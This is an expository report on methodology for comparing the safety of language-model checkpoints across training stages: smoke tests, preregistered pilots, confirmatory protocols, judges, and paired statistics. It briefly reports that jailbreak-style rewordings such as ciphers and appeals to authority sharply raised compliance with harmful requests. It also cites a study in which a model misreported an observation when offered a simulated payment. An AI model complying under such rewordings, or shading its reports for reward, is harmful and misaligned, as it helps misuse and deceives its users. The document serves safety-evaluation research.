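# Staged safety evaluation across model checkpoints: the blinded smoke test, the preregistered pilot and the confirmatory protocol

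## What the three stages are and what each one may conclude

Staged safety evaluation is a way of organising a study of whether training made a language model safer or less safe. The study compares checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at different points in training or at different releases. It begins with a smoke test, a very small run that checks whether the evaluation pipeline works from end to end. A pilot then measures the quantities that the main study's design depends on. The main study follows a confirmatory protocol, a frozen plan for testing the main hypothesis on data that nobody used to form it.

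A model can become more or less safe as training goes on, so it is worth comparing checkpoints. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The post-training stages follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference optimization, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

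*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL post-training, gives reasons for this order in the case of a deployed web agent. SFT comes first because RL has nothing to grade until the agent can produce valid attempts. Preference training comes before RL because RL optimizes strongly for task reward and, without that earlier training, may weaken a guardrail to gain a few points of completion rate. If that is right, a checkpoint saved after RL could be less safe than the one before it, and a developer who tested only the earlier checkpoint would not know.

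### From prompts to an unsafe rate

An evaluator sends a fixed set of prompts to a checkpoint and stores the responses. A judge, which may be another language model or a simple rule, then labels each response as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe rate is the share with the unsafe label. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, write it as

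$$\widehat{U} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik})$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ the number of responses per prompt, and $h$ equals 1 if the judge finds that response $y_{ik}$ gives substantive help with the harmful request $x_i$, and 0 otherwise.

The unsafe rate depends on what counts as the response. Latif and colleagues study reasoning models, which write out a visible trace before the final answer, and the trace can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. They therefore report one rate for final answers and another that counts a response as unsafe if either part is. Some responses break off before any answer appears. The answer-only rate excludes these, and the share of responses that contain an answer is reported with it. If 100 prompts yield 80 answers and eight are unsafe, the rate is 10%. Counting the 20 missing answers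 as refusals would lower it to 8%, and a checkpoint could then look safer by breaking off more often. More generally, coverage is the share of all planned responses and labels that exist in usable form.

The unsafe rate also depends on settings unrelated to training. When Latif and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, its answer-only unsafe rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% with the same weights. An unsafe rate therefore describes a combination of checkpoint, prompt set, judge and run settings. Provenance is the record of these for each result, including the code version.

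Training metrics cannot replace evaluation of generated responses. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, one DPO run reached near-perfect training accuracy, but the model still refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The training metric compares the probabilities of two given texts, so it does not measure the response a user sees, which the model must generate itself from the first word.

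For a worked example of checkpoints along a training path, Latif and colleagues evaluated twelve versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with an Instruct branch (ordinary chat) and a Think branch (reasoning). They took one response per prompt on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. These are some of the answer-only unsafe rates:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
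| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training as a whole made the model much safer on these prompts, but not every stage helped. DPO, which comes between SFT and RL, raised the rate in both branches, and both final checkpoints still had a higher rate than Instruct did after SFT. Think is worse than Instruct in every row, but Latif and colleagues don't conclude that reasoning training makes models less safe, because the branches also differ in their data and objectives. It is hard to tell from the rates alone whether the gap between 3.0% and 3.9% is an effect of training or lies within the noise floor, which is how much a measurement changes when nothing about the thing measured has changed.

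### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Exploratory research searches data for patterns worth testing. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, on data that was not used to form it. The same result deserves less trust when it comes from exploratory research. For example, twelve checkpoints allow 66 pairwise comparisons on a single benchmark, so the largest difference will probably look impressive even if training changed nothing.

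*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of neural networks that model fluids, tags every result to keep confirmatory and post hoc findings strictly apart. "Confirmatory" means that the team had committed the rule in a preregistration and evaluated it once on sealed data. "Post hoc" means that somebody chose the analysis after seeing the results it concerns, even if it uses confirmatory data.

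A preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of the questions, analyses and decision rules, made before anyone sees the outcomes. A team can still change its plan. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues value preregistration because it makes deviations visible, makes selective reporting easier to catch, and forces a team to think the analysis through before paying for data. Some teams deposit the record with a public registry. Others keep the file and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The hash can show that the plan has not changed, but outsiders still need a trustworthy date to know when it was written.

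A gate is a rule, also fixed in advance, that decides whether the study goes on to the next stage. The rule needs to specify more than a threshold. For each of its gates, *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) fixed the statistic, threshold, denominator and treatment of invalid cases before the relevant data existed. One gate required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between repeated readings of the same items, and the study failed it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) adds a failure branch to each gate, a written statement of what happens if the study misses the threshold. Without one, a team that misses the threshold has an incentive to dispute it. The study failed all three of its tabulated gates, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

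### The stages

The table sets out the staged design for a comparison of checkpoints.

| Stage | What it runs | What the team may see | What the team may change | What the team may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded smoke test | A handful of prompts, through every checkpoint and the judge | Coverage, errors and provenance; no safety labels or rates | Anything: prompts, settings, code, judge | The pipeline ran, on these weights and these prompts |
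| Preregistered pilot | A small sample, with repeated runs | The quantities named in its registration, including safety labels where those quantities need them | The design and hypothesis of the main study; the pilot's own registered analysis stays as it is | Estimates of those quantities; any new hypothesis, as exploratory |
| Confirmatory protocol | The whole frozen plan, on prompts that no earlier stage used | Progress counts until every run has finished, then the results, once | Nothing; the team logs any deviation it could not avoid | A verdict on the main hypothesis, for these checkpoints, prompts, judge and settings |

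"Blinded" means the people who can still change the design do not see safety outcomes, since knowing which checkpoint looks worse may influence their choice of prompts or judge. A pilot measures, among other things, the noise floor and the frequency of discordant pairs, which are prompts on which two checkpoints get different safety labels. If discordant pairs are rare, the main study needs many more prompts to detect a difference. A pilot can also be worth publishing if its team presents it as a pilot.

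The closest documented sequence comes from a study that compares images with text, not model checkpoints. Hasani Balyani (2026), in *Read, Then Shade?*, asked whether models that read images misreport the position of a red dot when the prompt offers a simulated payment for a shifted answer. The pilot ran one model on 100 scenes under a frozen protocol. It found no reliable difference in average shift between image and text, its main outcome (−0.30, interval −0.73 to +0.17). The estimate from the first 20 scenes had been −1.00, with an interval that excluded zero. A descriptive breakdown then showed that the model reported exactly the paid position in all 100 scenes when given the position as text but in only 68 when given the image, a difference the average had hidden.

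Hasani Balyani treated this as a new hypothesis. The next study had a new protocol, hash-frozen but not publicly registered, and 120 standard scenes that did not overlap with the pilot's. The same model complied in all 120 scenes with text and in 87 with images, giving 33 discordant pairs, all in the predicted direction. Two of the three models in that study showed a significant gap. The models had first been screened on ten separate scenes, which were excluded from all results. To pass, a model only had to read the scenes and return valid output. This screening partly served as a smoke test, although it came after the pilot.

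Some runs also limit their claims to what a smoke test allows. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a development run on a language model and concludes only that the procedure ran on real activations. The confirmatory set stays sealed. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports 54 outputs from three models as a test of whether the pipeline is coherent, and says they are not evidence of safety differences between the models. Neither run was blinded as the table defines it. The first paper published its score difference, and the second published counts of policy compliance by model, which readers will use to compare the models despite the disclaimer.

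*Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026), a proposal for a brain-recording experiment, describes a pilot close to the one in the table. The pilot would be independent and non-confirmatory, and would estimate quantities such as data yield and the size of the residual noise without using the labels. The confirmatory restrictions are the best documented. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, the team reads each held-out model's results once, after all runs are complete, and any later repair to the test software voids that model's held-out status. Such rules can be hard to keep. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the team planned to withhold outcomes until all sixty final checkpoints were ready, but the pipeline evaluated each one as it finished, and the team had seen outcomes before it corrected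 a denominator and issued the verdict. The team reports that it did not change the protocol in response to those outcomes, but concedes that the intended protection was lost.

No standard prescribes the whole sequence. Carro and colleagues find no generally established protocol for AI evaluations of any kind, apart from the specific practices of frontier developers. The parts of the staged design come from software testing, data mining, psychology, medicine and physics. The recommendation to use them in this order for checkpoint comparisons, starting with a blinded smoke test, is based on argument.

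### The same words for different things

The sequence of stages has no standard, so neither does its vocabulary, and "pilot" is the least consistent term. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), first released in March and revised in October, tested how measured safety changes when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that splits up a task or adds further model calls. The main study analysed 60,112 responses from six models. Gringras acknowledges that the paper uses "pilot" in two senses. One is an engineering run that, in this report's terms, was a large smoke test. It used about 5% of the data, roughly 130 cases per configuration, and served only to validate the pipeline. Gringras discarded the run's data before the analysis, and they informed none of the main hypotheses.

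The other meaning covers exploratory probes with 50 cases per condition. As instructions to check its answers for bias became more insistent, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2 on a bias benchmark fell from 94.0% to 82.0%. The probes shaped the hypotheses that Gringras then registered for a second phase. Gringras writes that they "reduce the predictive novelty" of that phase's results, since a prediction is a weaker test when its author has already seen a similar effect on a smaller scale.

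How much less is debatable. The probes had covered three of the six models, and in the second phase accuracy also fell in the other three, by 4.0, 4.3 and 22.0 percentage points. Suggesting hypotheses is also a legitimate use of a pilot, as Hasani Balyani's study shows. More seriously, all 600 items in the second phase also occur in the main dataset, although the protocol called for a fresh sample, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. The paper therefore presents the results as descriptive. New items and the registered tests would have fixed most of the problem the probes caused.

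"Pilot" may have more than two meanings. The paper also describes a "scaled pilot" of 200 items, a ten-item pilot with items chosen by their earlier outcomes, and a set of "pilot experiments" that motivated the registered design. The registration for *IatroBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by Gringras, excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores in one part of that analysis came from "Pilot 3", a deviation that the *IatroBench* paper discloses. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the pilot is a complete evaluation of 14 released models, and the confirmatory test covers only the first eligible model to appear after registration.

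Other terms vary in meaning too. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a "gate" is a filter that decides how to score a single item. The pilot of "double-blind" evaluations that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August was a trial of a technology. Its blinding kept the model's weights from the evaluator and the test prompts from Google, but did not affect who sees the outcomes. The use of "confirmatory" can change even within one project. An earlier post by Gringras, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, calls an experiment on answer formats confirmatory. The October revision of the paper calls its format experiment "pre-data exploratory", because Gringras froze the design before collecting the data but only after the main results had suggested the question.

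## Choosing the checkpoints, the prompts and the main comparison

A team needs at least a provisional design before it can run the smoke test. It chooses checkpoints, prompts and a judge, and it names one difference between two checkpoints as the main result. Each choice limits what the team can conclude from the final result.

### Which checkpoints

Released checkpoints are the easiest to get. The Allen Institute for AI published the weights of OLMo 3 after every post-training stage, along with the training data, so Latif and colleagues could evaluate twelve versions without training any themselves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute made these versions, and the stages are less tidy than their names suggest.

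The Instruct branch, for example, starts its SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than from Base, because the developers found that this gave better results. Instruct has therefore been trained on reasoning traces too, and then on direct answers. This is another reason why the gap between the branches can't measure the effect of reasoning training. The Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. For both SFT and DPO, the developers tried several settings and chose among the candidates using their evaluation suite and some informal tests.

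The training data also changed from stage to stage. Prompts from three safety datasets make up about 5% of Instruct's SFT prompts and 10% of its DPO prompts. The RL data covers maths, code, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category. If the unsafe rate rises between SFT and RL, the cause could be the RL algorithm, the lack of safety prompts, something in the chat data, or the DPO stage in between.

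A team that plans to test "the RL checkpoint" needs to specify which one, because RL training varies in data, rewards and length. Five of the twelve checkpoints were trained with RL directly from Base, without SFT or DPO, using different data and rewards. Their SORRY-Bench rates ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%. The length of training also matters. When the developers continued RL on the larger 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps with the same dataset, their own safety score (higher is safer) rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

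A comparison of released checkpoints can show that one set of weights gives more unsafe responses than another under the prompts and settings tested. This is often all a developer needs to decide which version to release. The comparison does not show which part of the training caused the difference.

Finding a cause requires a training experiment. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an early checkpoint of a small OLMo 2 model and trained each on another 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of a different kind of text. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO, with three random seeds. After SFT, the copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. After DPO, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had last trained on ordinary web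 text, but by 24.0 points in the copy that had last trained on safety-related text. RL on a simple arithmetic task had a similar effect, with drops of 16.9 and 6.1 points.

Only the last portion of pretraining differed, so Lu and colleagues can attribute the gap to it. The text a model trained on before SFT affected how much refusal it lost in DPO, and no test after SFT revealed the difference. A rise at DPO in OLMo 3 is therefore weak evidence about DPO in another model family. This dependence may be weaker in released models, though, because the advantage of the safety text shrank to about half a point when the starting checkpoint had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, which is closer to how developers train the models they release.

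Training seeds also limit how far the results generalise. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. For a checkpoint at 504 billion tokens, the average advantage of the safety text was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so a single run could well have shown a disadvantage. A public release usually includes only one checkpoint per stage, so a confidence interval calculated over prompts covers uncertainty about those particular weights. It does not measure how much the results would vary if the same recipe were run again. A team with one seed should therefore limit its claim to the checkpoints it tested.

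### Templates and decoding settings

Chat models use a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Base models have not learned to use these markers and may continue a harmful request, for instance by writing similar requests, instead of answering it. A judge that checks for substantive help will label this output safe even though the model did not refuse. The 39.0% unsafe rate at Base therefore does not mean that Base refused the other 61.0% of requests.

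Latif and colleagues gave Base the raw text of each request and used chat templates for the later checkpoints. This is sensible, since a template would probably confuse Base, but the fall from Base to SFT then mixes the effects of a change of format, the ability to answer at all, and learned refusal. Base is useful as background, but two checkpoints that share a template make a better main comparison.

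Decoding settings control how the model turns its probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while a higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely. For Instruct after SFT, the SORRY-Bench unsafe rate stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% up to a temperature of 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, the text was so degenerate that SORRY-Bench's own judge detected no harmful help. A team comparing checkpoints should use the same decoding settings for all of them, preferably close to those users will have.

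Greedy decoding does not remove the variation between runs, although in principle it gives the same response every time. When Latif and colleagues ran Instruct after SFT twice at the same greedy setting, only 63% of the SORRY-Bench responses were identical, and the unsafe rate was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other. The rate for Instruct after RL is also 3.9%, so the apparent rise of 0.9 points from SFT to RL is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same checkpoint.

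Averaging over several responses per prompt reduces the noise from random generation. In a separate experiment on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, a version with extra safety training scored 3.0 points above the original in one greedy evaluation and 5.5 points below it in a second evaluation of the same checkpoints. Latif and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on eight sampled responses per prompt. More responses can't make up for having too few prompts, though, because prompts also differ in how easily they draw out unsafe help.

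The limit on response length also differed, at 12,000 tokens for Think and 1,024 for Instruct. Reasoning models need the space, but a short limit can cut off a harmful answer before it becomes useful. Comparing checkpoints within one branch largely avoids this problem because they share the same limit.

### Which prompts and which judge

SORRY-Bench has 440 basic requests, ten in each of 44 categories of harm. The public part of AILuminate has 1,200 requests covering twelve kinds of hazard. A model's unsafe rate can fall on one set and rise on the other. From SFT to RL, Think's unsafe rate fell by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 1.5 on AILuminate. Pooling all prompts gives a rise of about 0.7 points, because AILuminate is larger, while weighting the two sets equally gives a rise of 0.1. A team that uses several prompt sets should decide on the weights before it sees the rates, or choose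 one set for the main result and report the others separately.

Direct requests also leave much of a model's behaviour untested. Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including slang, appeals to authority, ciphers and translations. On the original wording, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of requests and VibeThinker-3B with 38.5%, according to SORRY-Bench's judge. Under the most effective style for each model, the order reversed, with Qwen2.5-1.5B complying with 91.5% and VibeThinker-3B with 58.8%. A team interested in ordinary misuse may prefer direct requests, and one worried about determined attackers needs the reworded ones, but either team should limit its conclusions to the kind of request it tested.

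A harmful prompt set needs benign prompts beside it, because a checkpoint that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero but is useless. The benign prompts are mainly there to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially those that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the copy that kept more of its refusals after DPO also refused more harmless or borderline requests on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in the harmfulness of the two copies' responses. Without the benign prompts, the result would have looked like a clear gain in safety. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of benign prompts cannot measure over-refusal and call for a test designed for this, such as XSTest.

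The choice of judge can matter even more than the choice of prompts. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching the first 300 characters for ten patterns such as "I cannot". This is quick, and it agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of responses, but it measures refusal, and a response can avoid refusing without giving any useful help. Latif and colleagues' main judge, a general language model, looked for substantive help with the harmful request. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which also looks for fulfilment of the request, gave much higher figures:

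| Instruct checkpoint, on SORRY-Bench | Main judge | SORRY-Bench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| After RL | 3.9% | 24.1% |
| Change from SFT to RL | +0.9 points | +9.9 points |

Safety appears hardly to have changed in the first column, but the change in the second looks alarming. The judges apply different rules, so the results don't contradict each other. In a confirmatory study, the judge and its instructions are part of the hypothesis, so a team that picked a judge after trying both would be choosing its result. Whether a judge applies its rule consistently is a separate problem.

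The developers' tests add to the doubt about the rise at DPO. The safety score of Ettinger and colleagues, averaged over three runs, improved at DPO from 65.8 to 67.7 for Think 7B and from 89.5 to 89.9 for Instruct 7B. Latif and colleagues found that both models became less safe at this stage. The developers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6, while Latif and colleagues used greedy decoding. The rise at DPO appears in both branches, on both prompt sets and with both judges in the table, so it probably isn't noise, but it may be specific to one way of measuring safety.

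### Which contrast is primary

Four checkpoints allow six pairwise contrasts. If safety improved steadily at every stage, the choice among them would affect the size of the result but not its direction. In OLMo 3 the path goes down, then up at DPO, and then in different directions. These are the changes in the answer-only unsafe rate under the main judge, in percentage points:

| Contrast | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
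|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL minus Base | −35.1 | −25.6 | −31.4 | −20.1 |
| DPO minus SFT | +2.3 | +4.1 | +3.3 | +4.4 |
| RL minus DPO | −1.4 | +0.9 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
| RL minus SFT | +0.9 | +5.0 | −1.3 | +1.5 |

From these data, a team could claim that post-training greatly improved the safety of Think (RL minus Base), that RL improved it (RL minus DPO), or that preference training damaged it (DPO minus SFT). Each claim describes the measurements correctly but answers a different question, so a team that has not chosen its question in advance can pick the most attractive claim after seeing the table.

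Instruct after SFT had the lowest SORRY-Bench rate of the twelve checkpoints, but the lowest of twelve noisy measurements is probably a little too low, as the second run at 3.9% suggests. If a team picks this checkpoint as its reference because it looked the safest, later checkpoints will tend to look worse even if nothing has changed. Picking it for its place in the training sequence is fine.

Registering one primary contrast also avoids the much stricter significance threshold that multiple comparisons require. Latif and colleagues compared Think after RL with Instruct after RL on SORRY-Bench and found a difference of 3.67 points, with a p value of 0.0090. (A p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally safe.) As a single registered hypothesis, this result would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the comparison was one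 of six, and the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowers it to about 0.0083, so the result is not significant after correction. Latif and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

Every checkpoint in a study should receive the same prompts, and the analysis should compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt. Suppose that $b$ prompts are unsafe only at the later checkpoint and $c$ prompts are unsafe only at the earlier one. With one response for each of $n$ prompts, the difference in unsafe rates is

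$$\widehat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Prompts that are safe at both checkpoints, or unsafe at both, cancel out, so all the information about the direction of the change is in the discordant pairs. If the checkpoints were equally safe, a discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test uses this to calculate a p value:

$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\, 2^{-(b+c)},$$

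with a maximum of 1.

For example, Think and Instruct both answered 436 SORRY-Bench prompts, since a loading error had removed four. Think gave 33 unsafe answers and Instruct gave 17. The paper reports the p value but not the number of discordant pairs, which are prompts where only one checkpoint's answer was unsafe. Only one split fits the p value and these totals: 25 prompts got unsafe answers only from Think, nine only from Instruct, and eight from both. The difference in unsafe rates is $(25-9)/436$, or 3.67 percentage points, and the test calculates the probability that 34 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to nine.

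Pairing makes the estimate more precise because both models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. With $\bar h$ for a checkpoint's average unsafe label on a prompt, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\Delta}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\bar h_{1}) + \operatorname{Var}(\bar h_{2}) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\bar h_{1}, \bar h_{2})\right].$$

The covariance is positive when the two checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts, and a positive covariance reduces the variance of the estimated difference. In this example, a simple 95% interval extends about 2.6 points on either side of the estimate. If each model had answered a separate set of 436 prompts, the interval would extend about 3.1 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would take about 40% more prompts per model. Pairing is likely to improve precision more for two neighbouring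 checkpoints of one model if they fail on more of the same prompts.

Pairing removes the differences between prompts but not those between training runs, and it can't correct for a judge that favours one checkpoint's style. It also needs usable labels from both checkpoints. If either stops partway through its response to a prompt, that pair is lost, and if one checkpoint does this mainly on difficult prompts, the comparison will include fewer difficult prompts.

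### A hypothetical study

Consider a team that has the Base, SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints of one model family. It wants to know whether the training after SFT has undone some of the safety that SFT provided. Its primary contrast is

$$\Delta = U_{\mathrm{RL}} - U_{\mathrm{SFT}},$$

where $U$ is the unsafe rate on the same harmful prompts, with the same judge, template and decoding settings. A positive value means that the RL checkpoint is less safe. Lu and colleagues use the same kind of measure, the change since SFT, because a model can end up with a high refusal rate either by starting high or by losing little.

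This contrast covers DPO and RL together. The team reports the changes from SFT to DPO and from DPO to RL as secondary results. These add up to the primary result and show at which step the change occurred, but not what caused it. The team includes Base only as background. A set of benign prompts shows whether a lower unsafe rate comes with more over-refusal. The team has one checkpoint per stage, so its claim will be about these weights.

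The team also decides that the smallest difference that matters is 4 percentage points, or four more unsafe responses for every 100 harmful requests. This margin is a judgment about consequences and can't be derived from statistics. The team would delay a release over a rise of 4 points but not 1. In OLMo 3, the change in Instruct from SFT to RL would fall below this margin on SORRY-Bench (+0.9) and above it on AILuminate (+5.0), so the team has to specify its prompt set along with the margin. The number of prompts it needs depends on how often one checkpoint responds safely and the other does not, which the team doesn't yet know.

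## Why the first run should hide the safety results

The hypothetical team now has its checkpoints, prompts, judge and primary contrast, but hasn't run anything yet. Its first run will probably go wrong somewhere. A template may lack a marker, the judge may return text the parser can't read, or the model may reach its token limit before it answers. A smoke test is meant to find such faults, and the team must be free to fix them.

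Many problems can be fixed in more than one reasonable way. Suppose some responses from the RL checkpoint break off before the answer. The team can raise the token limit, run those prompts again, exclude the responses, or count them as safe because they contain no harmful help. Each option is defensible, and each can give a different unsafe rate. Hiding the rates keeps the team from knowing which option makes the RL checkpoint look safer, so it has to choose on other grounds, such as which option best matches what users will see.

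Seeing the safety results during the first run can bias a study even when everyone is honest, because results affect where people look for errors. If the RL checkpoint looks much less safe than the SFT checkpoint, a careful researcher will read the unsafe responses, find two that the judge mislabelled, and rewrite the judge's instructions. If the checkpoints look equally safe, the researcher will probably move on, even though the judge may have missed harmful responses. Even if every correction is right, together they push the result in one direction.

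Richard Feynman described the same habit among physicists who measured the charge of the electron after Robert Millikan. Those who got a number well above Millikan's searched for a reason why it was wrong, while those who got a closer number "didn't look so hard" (quoted in Golub, 2023, *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*). According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, the mistake is to stop looking for bugs when the result agrees with the accepted value. The experimenter should stop only when all substantial biases are accounted for.

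### Twelve ways to analyse one comparison

Suppose the team could use any of three benchmarks, two judges and two rules for excluding incomplete responses. That gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ analyses of the same question. If the checkpoints are equally safe, each analysis has a 5% chance of a significant difference at the usual threshold. If the twelve were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

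$$1-(1-0.05)^{12} \approx 0.46.$$

In practice the analyses are correlated. Two judges label the same responses, and two exclusion rules keep most of the same data, so false positives tend to occur in the same studies and fewer studies contain at least one. For two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the chance of at least one false positive is about 32% if every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, and about 19% if the correlation is 0.8. It falls to 5% only if all twelve analyses always agree on significance, because the first analysis alone produces a false positive in 5% of studies, and any other analysis that is significant when the first is not adds to that.

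A developer may be more tempted by the opposite error, concluding that training did no harm when it did, because that is usually the result the developer wants. Suppose the RL checkpoint really is less safe, and each analysis has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With twelve independent analyses, there is a 93% chance that at least one would miss it. Correlation between the analyses lowers this figure too, but never below 20%. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a similar bias among experimenters, who are reluctant to claim a departure from the null hypothesis.

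These percentages apply directly to a team that chooses its analysis and tests its hypothesis on the same responses. The staged design reduces the danger by using new prompts for the main study. Chance fluctuations on the smoke test's prompts will not carry over, but a consistent difference between judges will. The two judges that Latif and colleagues used differed in this way on OLMo 3 Instruct. If a team noticed such a gap in its smoke test and kept the milder judge, that choice would affect every later stage. The final p value would be valid for that judge, but the team would have chosen the judge for a bad reason.

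### Whether a tiny run can mislead anyone

The first run should hide its safety results because they can influence the team without being informative. A smoke test with 20 prompts can't show which checkpoint is safer, and small samples produce the most extreme results.

Suppose SFT and RL are equally safe and get different labels on one prompt in ten, equally often in each direction. With 20 prompts, a different label on a single prompt changes the gap between their observed rates by 5 percentage points, more than the team's 4-point margin. The rates will differ about 70% of the time, and by at least 10 points about 27% of the time. With 440 prompts, a 10-point difference would practically never occur. In most smoke tests, the team would therefore see a difference that seems to matter but is only noise. The early estimate in Hasani Balyani's pilot, also based on 20 items, shrank sharply once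 all the scenes were included.

Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they look at a trial early. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the US FDA's edition of a draft international guideline on trials whose design may change partway through. It warns that an early interim analysis can give highly variable estimates and lead researchers to choose an inferior dose. If researchers adjust the sample size based on the estimated effect but analyse the trial in the conventional way, the false-positive rate can more than double.

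A team that investigates bad news more thoroughly than good news introduces a systematic bias. It will search for responses wrongly labelled unsafe if the smoke test shows the RL checkpoint to be 10 points worse, but may not search at all if the test shows it to be 10 points better. Noise favours neither checkpoint on average, so a team that investigated every surprising difference equally hard would make errors in both directions.

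### A cheap search that leaves no trace

Trying another version of an evaluation costs very little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Recruitment and payment limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try on people, but with a language model another version takes seconds and costs pennies. The published paper may then describe one prompt or parsing rule without mentioning the others the researcher tried.

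Vaccaro's list of these choices includes several that come up in a smoke test: how to parse responses, which responses count as valid, when to query the model again, and whether to retry or exclude a refusal. Vaccaro uses the term "garden of forking paths", from the statisticians Gelman and Loken, for the many defensible ways to analyze the same data. A researcher who tries only one of them can still go wrong, because they may have chosen it based on what the data looked like.

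Vaccaro showed how much a result can depend on choices of design and analysis by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The tests covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some combinations showed a reverse effect, some showed none, and some showed a stronger effect than is typical in people.

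Vaccaro presents this as an illustration, and it exaggerates the freedom a team has when comparing two checkpoints. Most of the combinations change the model or the task, so they may measure effects that really differ. Only the outlier rule is purely an analysis choice. Vaccaro also notes that standard benchmarks leave less room for such choices than behavioural experiments do. A team using SORRY-Bench can't rewrite the requests without anyone noticing, but it can still change the judge, template, token limit and exclusion rule.

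Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cost used to limit researchers' search through versions of an experiment, and that preregistration can now limit it instead. Publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the earlier ones.

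Vaccaro would address early testing through disclosure rather than blinding, with researchers reporting how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. This is useful, but a reader who learns that a team tried fifteen prompts still can't calculate how much less to trust the result. A blinded smoke test avoids part of this problem because the team can try fifteen versions without learning which one gives the safety result it wants. This case for blinding rests on argument and on precedents from other fields, and Vaccaro does not test it.

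### Blind analysis in physics

Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement made "without looking at the answer". In an early example from 1933, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to choose an arbitrary value near 340 degrees. Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

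Later experiments hid the answer in software. The KTeV experiment measured a small asymmetry in the decay of particles called kaons. If $x$ is the true result of the fit, the team saw only

$$x_{\text{hidden}} = s\,x + C,$$

where $s$ was secretly either $+1$ or $-1$ and $C$ was a secret random constant. The physicists could see how much a correction changed the result, but not whether it moved the result towards the value they expected.

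In searches for rare events, the team instead hides the data in the region where a signal would appear. It can still develop its methods on control samples, such as events that fail one of the selection requirements. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), a team that uses some early data to define its analysis must leave those data out of the final result to call the analysis fully blind. The staged design follows the same rule by excluding the smoke test's prompts from the main study.

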